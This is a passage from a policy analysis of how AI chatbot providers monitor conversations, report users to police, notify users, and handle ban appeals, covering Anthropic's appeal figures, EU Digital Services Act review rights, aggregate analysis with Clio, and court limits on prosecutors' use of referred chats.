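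Five of the six companies in the audit already promise, with exceptions, to tell users when a government asks for their data. Google and Meta also promise delayed notice after an emergency. Cheon and colleagues recommend extending this practice to referrals that companies make on their own initiative. A company would tell the user once the risk had ended, unless doing so would obstruct an investigation, increase the danger or breach a legal duty of confidentiality. It would also record its reasons for any delay. This is only a recommendation because none of the rules they studied requires a company to tell users without being asked. US health privacy law, for example, lets patients get a list of disclosures if they request one.

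It is hard to know when the danger has passed. A provider usually depends on the police to tell it, and officers often don't report back, as has happened with child abuse tips. If the provider waited for confirmation, many users would never be told. It could set a date, perhaps 90 days after the referral, and tell the user then unless the police had given a reason to wait. Where a relative or an intended victim might be at risk, the police should decide whether to extend the delay, because they are more likely than the provider to know whether the user lives with that person.

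Late notice of a report does little to help an abuser avoid detection. He learns that a particular conversation was serious enough to report, but probably not which words triggered the software. The greater risk is that he blames someone around him for the report, so the notice should make clear that the company made it.

### Whether notice frightens users into silence

Telling users about monitoring may discourage those who confide in a chatbot because they think no human is listening. The teenagers who heard a doctor explain the exceptions to confidentiality were less willing to return than those who were promised unconditional confidentiality, and chatbot users who have never thought about monitoring may react the same way.

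Cheon and colleagues think specific criteria for referral may reduce chilling effects, since users who can't tell what leads to a referral may avoid more than they need to. They acknowledge that they are arguing by analogy from studies of government surveillance, such as Penney's, which did not test whether a clear rule frightens people less than a vague one.

Notice could also reassure users who wrongly expect any mention of suicide to bring the police. Nobody knows how many users overestimate their privacy and how many underestimate it, so nobody can say which effect is larger. The police-referral experiment outlined earlier could help if it first measured participants' beliefs and added a group shown worked examples instead of a general warning.

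A provider can also word and time its notices so that they frighten people less. A notice that mentions only the police makes a rare event seem likely, so the notice should also explain that ordinary anger doesn't lead to a referral. If possible, users should see it before they disclose anything sensitive. Doctors explain the limits of confidentiality at the start of an appointment because a patient who hears about them after disclosing something private may feel tricked.

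Some users will stay silent however well the provider words its notice. Counting all of that silence as a harm of giving notice assumes that the provider was entitled to the disclosures it got by leaving people ignorant. Some of those users would not have confided if they had known the rules, and they could learn them from a news story at any time. They might then resent the concealment as well as the monitoring, as researchers did with Fable 5.

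OpenAI says it is "currently" not reporting suicidal users to the police. It would have to make that a lasting promise before telling these users in the chat that it won't report them, because reassurance works only if the company keeps to it.

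## Appeals, outside review and limits on later use

Users who think a provider banned them by mistake can usually appeal. But an appeal can't undo a police visit, so a fair procedure also needs rules on what the company and the police may do with a conversation, even one the software was right to flag.

### Anthropic's appeal figures

Between January and June 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts. It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, an overturn rate (the share of appeals that succeed) of 10.6 per cent.

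| Half-year | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals per 100 bans | Overturn rate | Reversals per 100 bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% | 0.14 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% | 0.14 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% | 0.12 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% | 0.37 |

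In early 2026 Anthropic's bans and appeals each grew nearly eightfold from the previous half-year, while reversals grew about 25-fold. Anthropic gives no reason on its Transparency Hub. Its software may have banned a large batch of accounts by mistake, its reviewers may have become more lenient, or it may have started banning a different kind of user. In August 2025 Anthropic said these bans were for breaches of its Usage Policy. By January 2026 it also mentioned its terms of service and its Supported Region Policy, which restricts where people may use Claude. This broader wording already accompanied the figures for late 2025, so it can't by itself explain the jump in early 2026.

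These rates don't measure how many bans were wrong. If the 11 million users who didn't appeal were innocent as often as those who did, Anthropic wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts in six months. If all the users who didn't appeal deserved their bans, the number is about 42,000. Neither figure is a firm limit, because reviewers also make mistakes, both in restoring accounts and in refusing to.

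Users who appeal are not a random sample of banned users. A spammer with hundreds of accounts will probably abandon them, while a paying customer who has done nothing wrong has good reason to complain, so those who appeal may be more likely to be innocent than the average banned user. But appealing is easy, so some guilty users will do it too, and some innocent users will be too embarrassed to appeal. A woman banned over a conversation about violent fantasies, for example, would have to ask a stranger to reread it. The mistaken bans that most affect what users are willing to disclose may therefore be the least likely to appear in appeal figures.

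The totals also mix different offences, because Anthropic doesn't break down its bans by rule. Someone who used Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it may have broken the rules without misusing the model.

An independent audit would give a better estimate of how many bans are wrong. If outsiders examined 2,000 bans chosen at random, whether or not the user had appealed, and found that 5 per cent were wrong, the margin of error would be about one percentage point. The auditors would have to read some private conversations, but far fewer than the provider's own staff read already.

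Appeals themselves weaken detection very little, because the ban can stay in force while a reviewer looks at the case. The main burden is staff time. At ten minutes each, 398,000 appeals would take about 66,000 hours, or the work of some 70 full-time reviewers for half a year.

### Whether appeals make decisions seem fairer

Tyler's model implies that a chance to be heard should make a ban easier to accept. *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) tested this in a large online experiment on automated moderation decisions. Compared with having no appeal, none of the several forms of appeal tested made people see the decision as more fair, accountable or trustworthy, or feel more in control.

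*AppealMod* (2023) points out that participants in the experiment responded to hypothetical scenarios, and that what they wrote could not change the outcome, which stayed unfavourable. The result therefore applies best to people whose appeals fail. That group is still the majority at Anthropic, where about nine in ten appeals in early 2026 did not lead to a reversal.

The participants' appeals suggest another reason for the result. Besides disputing the decision, participants objected to automation, inconsistent enforcement and the aim of moderating content itself. An appeal form can't settle these broader complaints. A chatbot user who thinks the company shouldn't have scanned her conversation won't be much happier if she can appeal, since appealing means asking the company to scan it again.

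People tend to want a human reviewer. According to *AppealMod*, many users ask for one in their appeals, and social media users in earlier research named direct contact with human moderators among the three best ways to improve the process. In *Contestability For Content Moderation*, Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues (2021) based their design recommendations on participants' proposals. In 2022, Henrietta Lyons and three co-authors found that people preferred reviews of algorithmic decisions that were quick, involved a human and let them take part.

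In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022), American Facebook users evaluated moderation decisions attributed to paid contractors, algorithms, expert panels or juries of users. They saw expert panels as more legitimate than algorithms or juries, but whether they agreed with a decision made a bigger difference than who had made it. If banned users think the same way, a provider gains more by making fewer mistakes than by offering a more elaborate appeals process.

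*AppealMod* describes a system that reduces the work of human review by asking banned Reddit users for more information before a moderator sees their appeal. In a four-month randomised trial, moderators read only about 30 per cent of appeals but granted roughly as many as before, apparently because insincere users gave up. An AI provider could similarly ask a banned novelist what she was writing and for whom. But someone banned during a crisis might also give up, and the provider would not distinguish that person from an insincere user.

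These studies all measured opinions about decisions or counted appeals. None followed people who had won an appeal to see whether they confided in the service again or had become more careful about what they told it.

### Articles 20 and 21 of the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires companies to give reasons for many restrictions (Article 17) and gives some users a legal right to challenge them (Article 20, reproduced in Prighter's copy of the chapter, *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*). An online platform must let users complain free of charge for at least six months after it informs them of a decision, such as removing a post or closing an account. It must handle complaints promptly and without being arbitrary, explain the result, and reverse decisions that turn out to be wrong. Suitably qualified staff must supervise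 decisions on complaints, which can't be left entirely to software.

Article 21 lets the user take the dispute to an outside body that a national regulator has certified as independent and competent. She doesn't have to complain to the platform first. In Prighter's copy, the body may charge her at most a nominal fee. If she wins, the platform pays the body's fees and her reasonable expenses. If she loses, she doesn't have to cover the platform's costs unless she clearly acted in bad faith. The platform must cooperate in good faith but can reject the outcome, and the user can still go to court.

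Both articles apply only to online platforms, meaning services that store users' material and make it available to the public. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue in *Between search and platform* that private ChatGPT prompts don't meet this test because nobody else can find them. They argue that conversations shared by link don't meet it for now either, because they aren't listed in a public directory, but that custom GPTs anyone can look up do. On this reading, someone whose GPT is removed from OpenAI's public catalogue has a clearer right to outside review than someone banned over a private conversation.

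OpenAI says that users may challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act, but doesn't say whether these include bans over private chats. OpenAI said that in 2024 it generally let users appeal when it terminated their accounts, and that a human agent reviewed these appeals. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only "some aspects" of Claude.ai, because the company considers the rest outside the Act.

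ChatGPT's new legal status doesn't help much with appeals. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated it a very large online search engine, making it the first chatbot with such a status (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). The designation covers the search function, which averaged about 185.6 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September (OpenAI, *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*), above the threshold of 45 million. The chat function has no designation of its own (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). Search engines aren't subject to the Digital Services Act's rules on appeals, Articles 20 and 21, unless they are also platforms.

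The designation may still produce evidence. From January 2027 OpenAI must assess the risks its service creates and submit to independent audits, and approved researchers can request data to study those risks. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating the chat function as a related system that the assessment must cover. If regulators agree, researchers could request the data on wrongful bans that companies don't currently publish.

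### How often European reviewers reverse decisions

Social media companies provide most of the available reversal data under the Act. The table combines figures from the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) and Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026). Appeals Centre Europe is a certified dispute body that handles complaints about six platforms, none of which is a chatbot.

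| Who reviewed what | Cases reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms, on appeals from their own users | 165 million | 30% |
| Outside bodies, on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, January–June 2025 | Over 1,800 | 52% of closed cases |
| Appeals Centre Europe, on removed posts | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, on posts left up after a complaint | Over 2,100 | 63% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, on suspended accounts | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

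These rates have the same weakness as Anthropic's, because users choose which decisions to challenge. Most of the platforms' decisions also probably concern single posts, which a reviewer may restore more readily than a whole account, so the rates don't show that Anthropic is three times as accurate as the platforms.

Account suspensions are the closest parallel to chatbot bans, and outside review of them has mostly failed. Users sent Appeals Centre Europe more than 5,000 eligible suspension disputes, but platforms rarely supplied the last post that had led to the suspension, and some said they couldn't find it. Without that post, the centre can only decide for the user by default, which helps the user only if the platform chooses to comply. Default decisions made up 7,378 of the centre's roughly 10,300 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026. Its overturn rate of 59 per cent does not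 count them as platform mistakes, and would be 88 per cent if it did.

Compliance varies widely by platform. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports figures from User Rights, another dispute body. TikTok ended up handling the disputed material as User Rights recommended in nearly 90 per cent of cases, compared with only about 13 per cent for Meta's platforms. Eder and Russo work for User Rights and so have an interest in such bodies gaining a larger role, but the low figure for Meta does not make the system look effective.

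An outside reviewer of a chatbot ban would have to read the user's private conversation, so correcting a mistake would mean exposing it to another stranger, though the user could consent to this when filing the dispute. The provider would need to save the passage on which it based the ban, so it couldn't later claim that it can't find the evidence. Review would do little to weaken detection, since the ban could stay in place during the dispute. But Appeals Centre Europe takes 65 days on average, and a person who relied on the chatbot late at night will have found something else by then.

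Neither article lets a user contest a report to the police. An outside body could examine a sample of these reports afterwards and tell the company where its reviewers had misjudged, but that would mainly protect future users.

### A human decision and a limited file

Even if the software and the reviewers are right that the man with a grudge against his former manager intends to attack the manager, the man and other people he has written about still have an interest in how the company reports him. Cheon and colleagues insist that a person make the decision, because an arrest is hard to undo and somebody should be responsible for setting it in motion.

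Human review takes time and misses some real plans. In the worked example earlier, reviewers dismissed 9 of the 90 real plans that the software had found, and a shortage of reviewers would cause far more to be missed. People prefer human reviewers when they appeal, but many who confide in chatbots do so because no human is listening. No study has tested whether promising human review before any referral makes users more or less open.

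Cheon and colleagues also require companies to give the police only the information needed to prevent the harm. US health privacy rules contain a similar limit, and Cheon and colleagues read the emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act as covering only communications related to the emergency. Without such a limit, an officer investigating the threat to the manager might also learn about the man's drinking, his wife's illness and his sister's immigration status.

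But a short file can be misleading, especially if it leaves out the chatbot's replies, as the files on the Brazilian farmer and the Florida man reportedly did. A sentence that reads like a plan may be the answer to a question the chatbot asked, or a line in a story it was helping to write. The company should send the threat and the exchanges around it, including the chatbot's replies, and leave out the rest.

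This could make detection harder. The man may have mentioned a rented storage unit in a conversation about moving house that no reviewer thought relevant. The company could preserve his other conversations while the police apply for a warrant, so the usual result would be a delay. As for cooperation, Cheon and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Tran and colleagues in which chatbot users' acceptance of disclosure to third parties depended on conditions such as informed consent and the removal of identifying details. That gives some support to limits in general, but a useful police report has to identify the user, and the study looked at what people find acceptable rather than what they go on to write.

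### Analysis that hides individuals

Providers can learn a lot about misuse without examining individual users. In December 2024 Anthropic described a system called Clio, in which Claude summarises each conversation while leaving out private details. Software then groups similar summaries, and Claude writes a description of each group. Clio drops groups that contain too few users or conversations and checks again for private information that was missed earlier. Analysts can see, for example, that many people are asking for help with a certain kind of fraud, but not who those people are.

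Clio has helped Anthropic find networks of spam accounts, because coordinated accounts tend to produce similar text. Anthropic has also used it to find errors by its ordinary classifiers, such as flagging harmless questions about combat in the game Dungeons & Dragons. Correcting an error like that spares a whole group of users from having a stranger read their conversations.

Aggregate analysis can't replace the monitoring of individual conversations, because a minimum group size hides cases like a lone man planning an attack. A provider that relied on it alone would lose nearly all its referrals for planned violence. Used alongside other monitoring, it doesn't reduce detection and probably improves it. If the provider can trace a group back to its accounts, users' privacy depends on who may do so and when.

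The evidence on cooperation is again indirect. Tran and colleagues' study suggests that removing identifying details makes sharing more acceptable. But software still reads every conversation that Clio analyses, and users who object to that may not be reassured that the analyst sees only a summary. Aggregate analysis could let a provider make the before-and-after comparison suggested earlier without anyone reading the conversations.

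### Court review before punishment

A referral may prevent an attack, but the user may still face prison for what he typed. Cheon and colleagues treat prevention and prosecution as separate uses of the conversation, each of which needs its own justification. They point to 42 U.S.C. § 290dd-2, a federal law on addiction treatment records, as a model for handling prosecution.

Congress adopted the core of the law protecting drug treatment records in the early 1970s, because people who used illegal drugs had reason to avoid a clinic if its records could convict them. Authorities cannot use the records of a federally assisted programme against a patient in criminal, civil or administrative proceedings unless the patient consents or a court orders it. The court must weigh the public interest against the injury to the patient, the doctor-patient relationship and the treatment services. Under the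 accompanying regulations, a court may allow investigators to use the records against the patient only for an extremely serious crime, such as homicide or armed robbery, and only if other ways of getting the information won't work.

The protection has exceptions. Clinics can disclose records in a medical emergency, report child abuse where state law requires it, and tell the police about a crime or threat against their staff. If lawmakers copied that last exception for AI providers, the rule would not protect the San Francisco man who named Anthropic's chief executive as his target.

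Under a similar law, Anthropic could still have reported the Florida woman's messages, and deputies could still have gone to her home to check whether she had a gun. But prosecutors would have needed a judge's permission before charging her based on the messages. The judge might have granted it, since she had threatened a shooting and claimed to have a new weapon. Someone who had only written out an ugly fantasy would be more likely to be left alone once the police had established that nobody was in danger.

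If the law covered only the copy the company volunteered, police could use that copy to get a warrant and then obtain the same conversation again without restriction. The addiction law prevents this by forbidding the use of protected records in warrant applications. Lawmakers would also need to limit the protection to emergency referrals, because a fraudster's instructions to Claude, for example, deserve no more protection than his emails.

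Court review would not reduce the number of plans that providers detect, but police might have to release a dangerous person whom they could otherwise have held and kept away from his target. Prosecutors would often have other evidence they could still use, such as the screenshots kept by the former girlfriend of the Florida man whom OpenAI reported.

An AI company can share less information with the police, but it can't restrict how prosecutors use what it shares, so that limit has to come from legislation.

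It is also hard to show that the addiction law achieves its purpose, because it applies across the United States and there is no similar group of American patients without it to compare. The best support comes from the Baltimore clinic after Maryland tightened its reporting law, and from Dallas after the federal government narrowed immigration enforcement. Both cases suggest that people respond to what the authorities may do with information if they know the rule. Addiction patients receive a written notice when they enter treatment, but chatbot users would probably have to learn of a new law from the chatbot itself.

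American states could pass such laws for their own courts. If some did so earlier than others, researchers could compare what users in each state told chatbots before and after its law, much as Gonçalves and colleagues compared counties under Secure Communities.
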